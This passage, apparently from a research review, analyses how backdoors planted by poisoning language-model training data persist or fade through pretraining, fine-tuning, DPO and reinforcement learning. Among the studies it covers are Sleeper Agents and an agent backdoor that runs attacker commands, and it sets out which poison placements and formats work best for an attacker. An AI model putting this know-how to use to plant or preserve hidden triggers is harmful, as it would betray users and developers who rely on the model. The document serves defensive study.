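Weight decay alone can't explain the first-quarter result. With the settings Wei and colleagues used, the formula above predicts that roughly half of an update made at the end of the first quarter would remain. Most of the forgetting must have come from training on the 75 billion tokens that followed, about three times the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size. In their runs of 500 billion tokens, the formula predicts that only about 5% would remain, so early text should be forgotten even more.

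Bordt and colleagues, by contrast, had found that questions whose copies were spread evenly had a stronger effect than questions concentrated towards the end. But they placed all copies at random and then sorted the questions by average position, so even their "late" questions could have copies from much earlier in training, and few would have had every copy in the final quarter. Their result suggests that spacing strengthens the effect when copies cover most of the run, but the timing runs show that packing every copy into the last quarter strengthens it more, at least for a model of this size.

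### How a backdoor fades during clean pretraining

These experiments measured how models forget facts and passages, but a backdoor could fade differently because clean text rarely contains its trigger. Souly and colleagues tested this with the language-switching backdoor in Pythia 6.9B. The three versions that had learned it from four batches of pure poison came from points 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into a training run of 143,000.

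The researchers used the same low learning rate for all three versions so that the only difference was how much clean text each had already trained on. With the original learning rates, the number of batches needed was about the same, but results were noisier for the earliest version, which had the highest rate. As Chang and colleagues also found, the model learned about as easily at every stage.

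The team then gave the latest version five poisoned batches, followed by clean text for the remaining 995 steps of the original schedule. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps:

success after t steps ≈ a − b · log₁₀ t

With this kind of decay, each tenfold increase in clean training removes the same number of percentage points. For example, if success were 90% after 10 steps and 80% after 100, it would be 70% after 1,000 and 50% after 100,000. These figures are invented. The measured curve covers less than 1% of Pythia's training, at its lowest learning rate. A backdoor planted halfway through training would be followed by about 70 times as many clean steps as the curve covers, most of them at higher learning rates, so its decay may not follow the same curve.

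Souly and colleagues also followed three backdoors planted from the halfway point, each with a different arrangement of poisoned batches. All three reached nearly 100% success before clean training began, then decayed differently. One fell faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depended on when the researchers measured them. With only three cases, the team does not propose a rule linking the arrangement of poisoned batches to the backdoor's persistence.

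One possible explanation is that the success rate had reached its ceiling, which would hide differences in how strongly each model favored German over English after the trigger. The margin in probability between the two languages might predict persistence better than the success rate does. A tester could record both during clean training, at intervals that grow tenfold, since most of the change comes early.

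A low success rate at the end of pretraining may mean that the model has forgotten the backdoor, or that the chat format is unfamiliar to it, as with the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. To tell which, a tester needs earlier measurements from the same run. If success was high and then fell, the model has probably forgotten something, but if it was never high, the test may not suit a base model.

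### Poison first, last or spread out in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs are short enough to repeat with the poison in different places. Souly and colleagues did this when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 or 10,000 examples in total, using the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. They placed the poisoned examples and the matching refusals at the start, at the end or at random positions among the harmless instructions. They also compared a constant learning rate with one that fell steadily during training.

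| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spread at random | Most effective | Most effective |
| All at the end | About as effective with 100 or more poisoned examples | Ineffective |
| All at the start | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |

Under the falling learning rate, poison placed late in training failed because the updates had become too small for the model to learn the backdoor. In the timing runs of Wei and colleagues, late texts did best even though the learning rate was falling, but it fell only to a tenth of its peak, and the models trained on some texts hundreds of times. Late placement probably helps only if the learning rate is still high enough for the model to learn the text from the number of copies it sees.

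When the poisoned examples came at the start, the model learned the backdoor, but later training on harmless instructions weakened it. In a longer run, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero within 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

One result does not fit this account. With a constant learning rate and 10,000 examples in total, 20 poisoned examples planted the backdoor when they came at the start of training but not when they came at the end. The harmless examples were the same in both cases, and the only difference was whether they came before or after the poison. Souly and colleagues conclude that training on harmless instructions first must have made the backdoor harder to learn, while the same training afterwards did not completely remove it. Fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end when the total was 1,000 instead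 of 10,000, which supports this conclusion.

They have no good explanation for the effect. It also contrasts with their pretraining experiment, where far more prior clean training made no visible difference. That experiment used thousands of poisoned sequences, which may have been too many for a small change in difficulty to show. Early poison was mostly ineffective across the full range of doses, so the 20-example result is not evidence that it is generally better for an attacker.

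### The last stage of pretraining

Olmo 3's pretraining ends with midtraining and long-document stages that use only about 3% of its tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate to near zero over such stages, so their effect on poison is hard to predict.

If the poison is in the main web corpus, the model can forget it during midtraining, when the text is cleaner. Midtraining is about as long as the roughly 100 billion tokens after which OLMo 7B had lost 87% of its gain on leaked test questions. But that measurement began partway through training, when the learning rate was higher. The smaller updates in midtraining should disturb the backdoor less, so the same amount of text would probably cause less forgetting.

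Very little clean pretraining follows poison in the midtraining mix. The mix is much smaller than the main corpus, so 250 documents of the usual length would make up 0.0004% of it, about 60 times their share of the main corpus. The low learning rate makes the attack less effective, as it did for late poison in fine-tuning. An attacker would also have to get the documents past stricter selection, although the Olmo 3 mix still includes ordinary web pages.

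None of the poisoning experiments described so far compared poisoning the main corpus with poisoning a separate midtraining mix. The most useful test would plant the same number of poisoned documents in each, keep the developer's real learning rates and measure the backdoor at the end of both stages. The closest existing evidence is from the timing runs, which used memorized text and one continuous learning-rate schedule.

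### Can a developer put poison early?

Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training so that the model can forget it. This is practical for medical records or licensed books, because the developer knows which documents to move. But poisoned documents are not labeled, and a developer who could identify them would delete them rather than move them.

Shuffling determines where unidentified poisoned documents appear in training. If n documents land at random positions, the average share of training left after the last one is 1 / (n + 1). For 250 documents, that is about 0.4%, or 24 billion tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. On average, 62 or 63 of the documents fall in the last quarter. Random placement therefore exposes the model to poisoned documents throughout training, including near the end, even though the attacker has no control over the schedule.

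A developer who can't find individual poisoned documents can still sort data by source, putting comment sections and unknown websites early in training and text from checked sources at the end. This requires enough trusted text to fill a long final stretch. It also changes what the model learns last, which may affect its other abilities.

Developers could also concentrate inspection on the end of the run, as Jagielski and colleagues suggest for private data. Clearing all poison from the last tenth of a corpus like Olmo 3's would remove only about 25 of 250 poisoned documents, but it would leave at least 590 billion clean tokens after the other 225. That is about four times the compute-optimal amount for a model with 7 billion parameters. In the study of leaked test questions, the small model had lost all measurable trace of the questions after five times its own compute-optimal amount. A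 backdoor might last longer, especially if it fades with the logarithm of the amount of clean training.

Poisoning early in training can also make a surviving backdoor harder to find. In Pythia, clean training quickly removed the false responses to lookalike triggers, which might have revealed the backdoor, while the response to the real trigger declined much more slowly. Souly and colleagues therefore think early poisoning has an advantage for the attacker, because it leaves a more precise backdoor.

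## What instruction tuning and preference training do to planted associations

Post-training on carefully chosen data could erase a planted association that survives pretraining, leave it unchanged or make it easier to trigger. Zhang and colleagues, who built chatbots, and Hu and colleagues, who built command-line agents, both found planted behaviours in their finished models, mostly after poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. In another experiment, however, training on 2,000 well-chosen examples removed a planted behaviour almost completely.

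### Four behaviours in chatbots

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, about 100 million of them poison. They trained a separate series of models for each of four planted behaviours: writing gibberish, repeating the prompt, complying with harmful requests, and favouring a chosen product or false claim. Only the first three had a trigger. The poison consisted of conversations between a user and an assistant, in different layouts from the one the finished models would use.

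The post-training data was clean. For instruction tuning, the team combined OpenAssistant, a public set of helpful conversations, with the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences from Anthropic that covers safety. Some of those preferred answers are unsafe, so the team filtered them with an automatic classifier. DPO then used the same two data sets. The team measured the behaviours after each stage but published only a few sample outputs from the base models, so the figures show what remained after post-training but not how much it removed.

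The gibberish backdoor was the strongest. After instruction tuning and DPO, the trigger still produced gibberish in up to 100% of answers. Without the trigger, poisoned and clean models produced gibberish at indistinguishable rates. The success rate showed no clear trend with model size, and the backdoor also persisted when much less of the pretraining text was poisoned.

Repeating the prompt is a security problem when a company has put confidential instructions in it. Zhang and colleagues compared poisoned models given the trigger with clean models given a handwritten request to extract the prompt. The smallest poisoned model revealed less than its clean counterpart, but larger ones revealed more, and the gap grew with repeated attempts. The researchers suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. This comparison is stricter than a test of persistence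 because the handwritten request already works on clean models. Even the smallest poisoned model may have retained the association, since a meaningless trigger should not make a clean model repeat its prompt.

Planted preferences also persisted. Poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models, for both products and false claims. The increases were at most about 25 percentage points, with no clear trend by model size. But these claims were not rare in the training data. Each of the 50 product pairs and 50 factual pairs had 40 training questions, for a total of 4,000. If the poison covered all of them and averaged 50 tokens per conversation, each question would have appeared about 500 times in training.

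The compliance backdoor failed at every size. In the first version of the paper, from October 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote that safety training had overwritten the backdoor, but in the version published in 2025 they reported that the models had never reliably learned it. One sample from a 7-billion-parameter base model was incoherent before any safety training. The failure is therefore not evidence that post-training removes backdoors. Answering a harmful request coherently may take more poison, or a more capable model, than writing gibberish.

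Limited ability may also explain why only one of the four behaviours varied consistently with model size. On eight standard tests, average accuracy rose from 47% for the smallest model to 51% for the largest. The original 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which trained on about 20 times as much text, averaged 63%. An effect that depends on ability would be hard to detect when the five sizes differ so little in ability.

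### An agent's backdoor, stage by stage

Hu and colleagues measured the backdoor's success after every training stage, so their results show when the behaviour changed. The planted command would let an attacker run code on the user's computer. One version of the backdoor responded to a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and the other to ordinary-looking text that could occur in a user's own request. The team trained three poisoned models for each combination of model size and trigger.

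Instruction tuning used about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line and coding tasks. DPO used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and the last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with checkable answers. The table gives the average share of triggered prompts on which the planted command appeared in at least one of 32 samples. It covers the more effective kind of poison, which stated the planted rule in ordinary prose.

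| Trigger | Parameters | Pretraining | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
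| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The behaviour can appear before instruction tuning, although the averages suggest otherwise. Among the three 4-billion-parameter base models with the ordinary-text trigger, one already produced the command on 85.0% of prompts, while the others did so on 1.3% and about 4%. After instruction tuning, all three were above 83%. All three had evidently learned the association in pretraining, but two rarely showed it in the unfamiliar chat layout before instruction tuning.

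Instruction tuning can also weaken a backdoor in one model even when the average rate across models rises. All three of the smallest base models with the ordinary-text trigger produced the command on at least 3.0% of prompts. After instruction tuning, the highest rate among them was 26.7%, but another model's rate fell to 0.2%. The average rose from 8.0% to 14.2%.

The later stages had much less effect. DPO moved none of the six averages by more than 1.2 percentage points. Reinforcement learning lowered five of them by between 1.8 and 4.1 points and raised the sixth slightly. Counting any success in 32 samples can understate a decline, because a prompt still counts if the command appears much less often but at least once. For the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the ordinary-text trigger, reinforcement learning lowered the rate per sample by a fifth, from 13.6% to 10.9%, but lowered the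 share of prompts with at least one success in 32 samples by only about 7%. In the largest models, the rate per sample did not fall overall. It was 48.7% after instruction tuning, 48.3% after DPO and 50.9% after reinforcement learning.

For both triggers, average success rose with model size after every post-training stage. The evidence is strongest for the ordinary-text trigger between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Final success rates ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three smaller models and from 87.9% to 96.7% across the three larger ones. If size made no difference, all three larger models would beat all three smaller ones only one time in 20. With the rare string, the ranges overlapped, at 0.3% to 9.4% for the smaller size and 3.8% to 20.0% for the larger. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Larger models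 may also have learned the association better during pretraining, and the base models scored too low to show which explanation is right.

The rare string worked about as well when the team inserted it at a random point in the request as when they put it in an attached note or log. The final rates for the 4-billion-parameter models were 12.5% and 10.5%, respectively. The placement of the rare string therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two triggers. But some of the gap may come from the test tasks, which also differed. Users in the ordinary-text test asked for help setting up software, where a command like the planted one is more plausible than in the unrelated file and log tasks of the rare-string test.

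The controls support the conclusion that the poison caused the behaviour. Clean models never produced the command. Poisoned models given a standard set of command-line requests without a trigger produced it at a rate of 0.0% after every post-training stage. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed or replaced, at most 0.06% of their samples contained the command.

Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor either. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model of the same size. At the end of training, the poisoned models got the first word of a command right 67.2% of the time and the clean model 64.6%. With only one clean model of each size, this small advantage is weak evidence of a real difference.

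### Stating a rule and showing examples

Hu and colleagues also tested a second kind of poison, made up of example conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the planted command. It was far less effective at the same 0.1% dose. The table compares final success rates in 32 samples.

| Trigger | Parameters | Poison that states the rule | Poison that shows examples |
|---|---|---|---|
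| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 0.0% |

The team's explanation is that examples teach the model a pattern of response, which clean conversations in post-training can easily overwrite. A stated rule is more like knowledge, which the model can use later in a new format. Clean tool-use data teaches the model to act as an agent but doesn't correct the rule.

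The stage results don't establish the overwriting part of this explanation. With the ordinary-text trigger, success rose from 0.0% after pretraining to 3.3% after instruction tuning in the 4-billion-parameter models that trained on example conversations, so there is no sign of overwriting there. The base models might have learned the pattern but been unable to express it in the new layout, or they might have learned it only for the layouts in the poison. Testing the base models in the poison's layouts would help separate these explanations.

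Examples can produce lasting backdoors. Zhang and colleagues used only examples, and their gibberish backdoor survived almost intact. Their setup differed from the agents' in two ways that might matter. Their chatbots had to learn to write gibberish or copy text from the prompt, whereas the agents had to recall one exact command. The agents' instruction tuning also included tens of thousands of command-line tasks that closely resembled the planted conversations but had other answers. Nothing in the chatbots' post-training conflicted so closely with writing gibberish after a trigger.

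### What the DPO loss acts on

DPO barely changed the agents' backdoor. Part of the reason may lie in its loss function, the quantity that training reduces. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write out the DPO objective. For one prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it amounts to

loss = −ln σ(β · m)

m = ln [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − ln [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

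Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before DPO. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin m measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than π₀ does. The setting β controls how quickly the loss levels off as the margin grows.

The two models are identical at the start, so m = 0 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, m rises to ln 2 + ln 2 ≈ 1.39. With β = 0.2, the value Hu and colleagues used, β · m ≈ 0.28 and the loss falls to about 0.56.

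The loss contains only the prompts and answers in the preference data. If no pair includes the trigger, no term rewards or penalizes the planted continuation after the trigger. DPO can still affect that continuation indirectly, because every prompt uses the same parameters. Let x* be a triggered prompt and y* its planted continuation. In the simplest form of training, one small update with learning rate η changes its log probability by approximately

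η · β · σ(−β · m) · g(y*, x*) · [g(y⁺, x) − g(y⁻, x)]

where g(y, x) is the gradient of ln π(y | x), a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change each parameter to make y more probable after x. The product of the two lists is large only if they point in similar or opposite directions. A preference pair about politeness and a planted computer command probably have little in common, so the product should be close to zero. If the triggered prompt is a harmful request and the pair contains a similar request without the trigger, the product could be large, and DPO would then lower the planted answer along with the rejected one.

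Sanderson and colleagues give an example of this second case, although they planted their backdoor during instruction tuning. Clean DPO or RLHF cut compliance with triggered harmful requests to near zero. The preference data never contained the trigger, though it did include many harmful requests. DPO also keeps updating the model on such pairs when it already refuses, because every pair's margin starts at zero, however good the model's answers are. This training suppressed the backdoor more than erased it, since poisoned preference data could revive the backdoor.

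The agent experiment is weaker evidence about DPO than its stable success rates suggest, because it used so little DPO. Instruction tuning took about 11,200 updates with a peak learning rate of 0.00004, while DPO took about 220 with a peak of 0.000001. The number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, a rough measure of how far each stage could move the parameters, was about 2,000 times larger for instruction tuning. More DPO on the same pairs might have changed the backdoor. The chatbots are a useful second case because Zhang and colleagues trained them with DPO on both helpfulness and safety data, and three of the four behaviours were still present afterwards.

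Reinforcement learning acts only on the model's own answers, so it probably did little to suppress the planted command directly either. The agents produced about 32,000 answers at this stage (16 for each of 200 tasks, in each of 10 passes). After post-training, poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.04% of samples on bare command-line tasks without a trigger. At that rate, it would have appeared about 13 times in 32,000 answers. The small declines at this stage therefore probably came from general changes in how the agents handled commands, not from penalties on the planted one.

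### Training directly against the planted behaviour

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues tested post-training that targets a planted behaviour, using their English-to-German backdoor. As a stand-in for safety training, they wrote 2,000 examples in which a user asked a question in German and the assistant answered in English. They treated German output as the harmful behaviour, and the examples were meant to teach the model to avoid it even when the user invited it. The examples apparently did not include the trigger.

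Pythia 6.9B had learned the backdoor during resumed pretraining, and only 250 updates of this training cut the attack success rate to almost zero. The result was the same for the poisoned base model and after varying amounts of ordinary instruction tuning on a data set of 52,000 examples.

The team also tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, after planting the backdoor by fine-tuning with 90 or 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. About 100 corrective examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, but even 1,000 did not reduce it to zero. Souly and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning service may have changed only a small number of parameters, which would make a backdoor easier to remove. By that reasoning, a backdoor from pretraining should be harder to remove, yet the one in Pythia almost disappeared. The two experiments differed in model, amount of poison and training method, so comparing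 them can't establish whether pretraining backdoors are harder to remove.

These results show that a small amount of targeted training can suppress a backdoor from pretraining, but they show less about what a developer would achieve in practice. The lesson "always answer in English" is very broad, and a model could follow it by hardly ever writing German. A developer can teach a similarly broad lesson about harmful requests, but only because the type of behaviour is known in advance. Someone who doesn't know that a model favours a certain product or will run a certain command has no reason to write examples against it. The authors say they did not assess persistence through realistic post-training.

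*Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that backdoors could survive safety training. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to show two kinds of backdoor behaviour. According to Souly and colleagues, the behaviours survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure, especially in smaller models. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviours after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data, so the study did not measure what happens to rare text in a pretraining corpus. Zhang and colleagues also point out that it is unclear whether an attacker could realistically get access after pretraining.

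### Does post-training remove only what it contradicts?

A simple hypothesis would explain many of these results: post-training removes planted associations that its data contradict and leaves those that its data don't address. Hu and colleagues make a similar point when they argue that clean data doesn't correct the planted rule. None of these experiments was designed to test the hypothesis, and they differ in many other ways, so it remains an interpretation. The table compares it with each case.

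| Planted behaviour | Relevant post-training data | Outcome | Does the hypothesis fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Coherent answers without the trigger | Persisted | Only if contradiction requires the trigger |
| Repeating the prompt | Ordinary answers without the trigger | Persisted | Only if contradiction requires the trigger |
| Product preferences and false claims | Probably little on the same comparisons | Persisted | Yes |
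| Compliance, planted in pretraining | Safe answers to harmful requests | Never reliably learned | No test |
| Agent's command, from a stated rule | Correct commands without the trigger | Persisted, with small declines | Only if contradiction requires the trigger |
| Agent's command, from examples | Correct commands without the trigger | Near zero before and after | No clear test |
| Switch to German | English answers to German questions | Near zero in Pythia, below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo | Only if contradiction doesn't require the trigger |
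| Compliance, planted in instruction tuning | Preferences about harmful requests without the trigger | Near zero | Only if contradiction doesn't require the trigger |
| Compliance, planted in Llama by fine-tuning | Harmless instructions | Near zero | No |
| Sleeper agents | Standard safety training | Persisted, mainly in larger models | Only if contradiction requires the trigger |

The hypothesis can't be right as it stands, because it relies on two different meanings of "contradict". Every coherent answer in the instruction data contradicts gibberish in a general way, without the trigger, yet the gibberish backdoor survived. The English answers contradicted German output in the same way, but that backdoor nearly disappeared.

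These cases may differ because of how much the model had to change. Instruction tuning pushes against each wrong next token in proportion to the probability the model gives it. If a poisoned model gives a gibberish token a probability of one in a million on an ordinary prompt, a coherent example pushes against that token with a strength of only one in a million. If the same model answers a German question in German with a probability of 90%, an English answer pushes against the first German word with a strength of about 0.9. The coherent example matches what the model already does, while the English answer teaches it something new about when to write German, which can carry over to prompts with the trigger.

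A revised hypothesis is that post-training removes a planted behaviour to the extent that it has to change the model on inputs similar to the triggered ones. This fits the agents, whose clean command-line tasks almost never brought out the planted command. It also fits the effect of clean DPO on compliance with harmful requests, because DPO updates the model on every pair from the start and the pairs resembled the triggered prompts. It fits the sleeper agents less clearly. Their planted behaviours may have survived because safety training seldom brought them out, but the difference between larger and smaller models would need another explanation.

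Training on 100,000 harmless instructions weakened the Llama compliance backdoor even though the instructions contained no refusals, so simple forgetting was apparently enough. This is a clear counterexample to the second half of the original hypothesis, that post-training leaves associations intact if its data doesn't involve them.

Yet the agents' backdoor survived more clean instruction tuning than that: five passes over about 144,000 examples, or roughly 720,000 in all, at a similar learning rate. The agents had learned the association from about half a million documents spread through pretraining, whereas the Llama model learned its backdoor in a short fine-tuning run. Meta had also already trained the Llama model to refuse harmful requests, so it went back to refusing when it forgot the backdoor. The agents had learned no competing response to their trigger. The amount of poisoned data,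 the stage of training and the presence of a competing response could each explain the difference, and no experiment has varied them separately.

Under the revised hypothesis, a planted tendency to comply with harmful requests should be fragile even when developers don't know what an attacker has planted, because safety data covers such requests thoroughly. A planted preference between two particular products should last longer, since post-training data rarely compares them. The chatbot experiments can't confirm this contrast, because the models never properly learned to comply with harmful requests. A researcher could test it by planting both behaviours in one base model, verifying that the model had learned both, and then post-training one copy with harmful requests in the data and another without them.

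## Whether post-training removes planted content or hides it

Some planted behaviours almost disappeared during post-training. Corrective examples cut the success of one backdoor in Pythia to nearly zero, and clean preference training did the same to a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. A chat test may find no sign of a planted association for three reasons. The association may be gone from the model's weights. It may still be there, but another answer, such as a refusal, may be more probable. Or it may be strong enough to appear in ordinary use, but not under the conditions of the test.

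It matters whether post-training removes a planted association or only hides it, because training often continues after a model is tested. When companies fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, they could bring back a hidden association but not a removed one.

### Telling the explanations apart

In the earlier invented example, a trigger word is linked to one of 2²¹ possible phrases. Suppose the planted phrase ranks first after the trigger, with a probability of 1 in 5. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse such prompts 99.999% of the time, which makes every phrase 100,000 times less probable. The planted phrase now appears once in 500,000 samples on average, but it still ranks first among the phrases, so its exposure is still 21 bits.

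A tester can therefore measure exposure twice, once in the plain-text format of a base model and once in the chat format of the assistant. The tester can also measure relearning speed by training the poisoned model and its clean twin on the planted association and checking whether the poisoned model learns it faster. The table lists the results expected under each explanation.

| Explanation | Exposure in plain text | Exposure in chat layout | Relearning compared with the clean twin |
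|---|---|---|---|
| The association is gone | Chance | Chance | No faster |
| Another answer outcompetes it | Above chance | Above chance | Faster |
| The test missed it because of the layout | Above chance | Chance | Faster |

The agents that Hu and colleagues trained at least partly fit the last row. Most of the base models rarely produced the planted command until instruction tuning taught them the chat layout.

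A test can also miss an association because it uses too few samples, and then the exposures look the same as when another answer is more likely. A test of ten samples will probably miss a behaviour that has a 2% chance of appearing in each sample, but users of a popular product will probably see it. Both may miss a behaviour with a chance of one in 500,000.

### Memorized text in aligned models

The best evidence that post-training can hide content comes from privacy research on "aligned" models, which are trained to act as helpful and harmless assistants. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study, though it is dated because it tested models from 2023. It counted how often a model's output contained at least 50 consecutive tokens copied from public training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran ChatGPT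 at the time, seemed about 50 times less likely to do this than earlier models. But when the researchers got it to stop answering like a chatbot, it produced training text 150 times as often as before, and three times as often as a related OpenAI model without the chat training. Queries costing $200 recovered more than 10,000 passages.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, added fine-tuning experiments from the same period. The team fine-tuned aligned models on 1,000 texts and looked for copied passages that were not in those texts. The table gives the share of output tokens in copied passages.

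| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ordinary documents | After fine-tuning on text already extracted from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% |
| Llama-2-Chat, 70 billion parameters | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The passages weren't in the fine-tuning data, so they must already have been in the models' weights. The size of the increase is harder to interpret because fine-tuning on extracted text may teach a model to prefer memorized passages in general. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of 16.87% therefore doesn't mean that it had memorized more than a model with a lower rate.

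Llama-2 allows a better comparison because Meta also released the base model, which copied at a rate of 4.11%. Fine-tuning restored the chat version's rate to only about a third of that. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the model may hold more text that is hard to extract, but post-training could also have erased some of the text.

### Memorization through reinforcement learning

Comparing an aligned model with its base model measures the combined effect of several training stages. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning separately, using a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on synthetic Python programs and found 319 that it had memorized, meaning that it completed them almost exactly and a control model did not. After reinforcement learning on other data, between 43% and 47% of the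 319 were still memorized by this definition. They write in the abstract that most memorized examples remain memorized, but these figures are slightly under half.

A second test used invented file paths containing people's names, each of which occurred in about 15 programs. The outcome depended on the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Penalty setting | Completions that reproduced a file path |
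|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.8% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% |
| 0.1 | 46.8% |
| 0.005 | 12.6% |

A strong penalty preserved whatever the starting model had memorized. With a weak penalty, most of the file paths disappeared from the output. But the researchers used greedy decoding, so a path that had gone from most likely to second most likely would look the same as one the model had lost. Measuring each path's exposure before and after training would have distinguished the two cases.

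The programs also came from the fine-tuning stage just before reinforcement learning, so the model had seen them much more recently than its pretraining text. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that research on how memorization persists through reinforcement learning is limited.

### Fine-tuning that brings text back

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) followed the same books through three stages of one model, Llama-3.1-405B. It measured what share of a book's words the model could reproduce in runs of at least five matching words, over 100 samples per excerpt. Coverage reached 92% in the base model and fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% after instruction tuning. The team then fine-tuned the model on novels by Haruki Murakami, and coverage of other authors' books rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

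Runs of five words can occur by chance, and in the experiments across authors about three-quarters of the covered words were in runs of fewer than ten. To test whether chance explained the coverage, Liu and colleagues scored books against output meant for unrelated books, and coverage was much lower. Some copied passages were also longer than 460 words, too long to be a coincidence.

In their controls, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, brought back about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami's did, while synthetic stories brought back very little. The researchers think training on Woolf reconnected the models to what they had learned in pretraining, because her novels were almost certainly in the pretraining data and the synthetic stories were not.

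Research on unlearning suggests that the sentence structure of fine-tuning data can also affect whether removed knowledge returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports fine-tuning unlearned models on harmless data that did not contain the removed answers. In one comparison, data with similar sentence structure restored the missing keywords after a few updates, while data on the same topic restored nothing even after many. A tester who chose the fine-tuning data by topic would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

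Other unlearning studies also found that knowledge survived its apparent removal. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), further training was the only method that reliably restored it, and training on the removed material worked fastest. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes recovering answers without training, by shifting the model's internal activations in a fixed direction. The researchers tuned the size of the shift on the same questions they were trying to recover, so their result is an upper limit on what others could recover. If training meant to remove specific knowledge often leaves it recoverable, ordinary post-training, which has no such aim, probably does too.

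These results don't apply directly to rare poison. A famous novel exists online in many copies and extracts, and Liu and colleagues found that books with more reader ratings had much higher coverage. A few hundred planted documents would leave a weaker trace, which fine-tuning on unrelated text might not bring back, so detecting it requires a more sensitive test.

### Relearning compared with a clean twin

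Relearning tests are sensitive because they don't require the association to appear in the output at all. Let L(u) be the log-odds of the planted answer after u updates of relearning, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all the alternatives. Then

gain(u) = L(u) − L(0)

savings(u) = gain(u) of the poisoned model − gain(u) of the clean twin

Subtracting L(0) removes any head start, which would otherwise make the poisoned model appear to learn faster. Positive savings mean that earlier training made the association easier to learn again.

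*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) applied this measure to invented facts in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Some facts appeared in the training data as complete statements, while for the control facts, the names and answers appeared just as often but never together. Each fact appeared as a complete statement in one run and as a control in another, so that easy and hard facts affected both groups equally. All the models then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones.

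The models relearned previously learned facts faster than they learned the control facts. Over the first 16 updates, average savings were 0.177 in natural-log units, meaning the odds of the right answer grew by about 19% more than for the control facts. In a rougher comparison, restoring a previously learned answer took about 18% fewer updates than learning a fact that had never appeared in training in any form. Practice with the question did not explain the advantage, because models that had first learned a wrong answer to the same question relearned no faster than the controls.

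The models in this experiment had only partly forgotten the facts. When relearning began, they still slightly favoured the facts they had once known over the control facts. Savings remained positive after a statistical adjustment for this difference. Zhou tried to produce deeper forgetting, but the training that achieved it left the model barely able to predict text.

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) shows that a speech recognition model can retain traces of a language even when its output shows almost none. The researchers trained models on one language and then switched them to another, imitating children adopted from abroad. In the German-to-French models, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as the 25.4% that a model scored on scrambled input. Across the study, models still relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never trained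 on it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never trained on the lost language. However, a whole language is far more training data than 250 poisoned documents, so the study doesn't show that rare poison leaves a similar trace.

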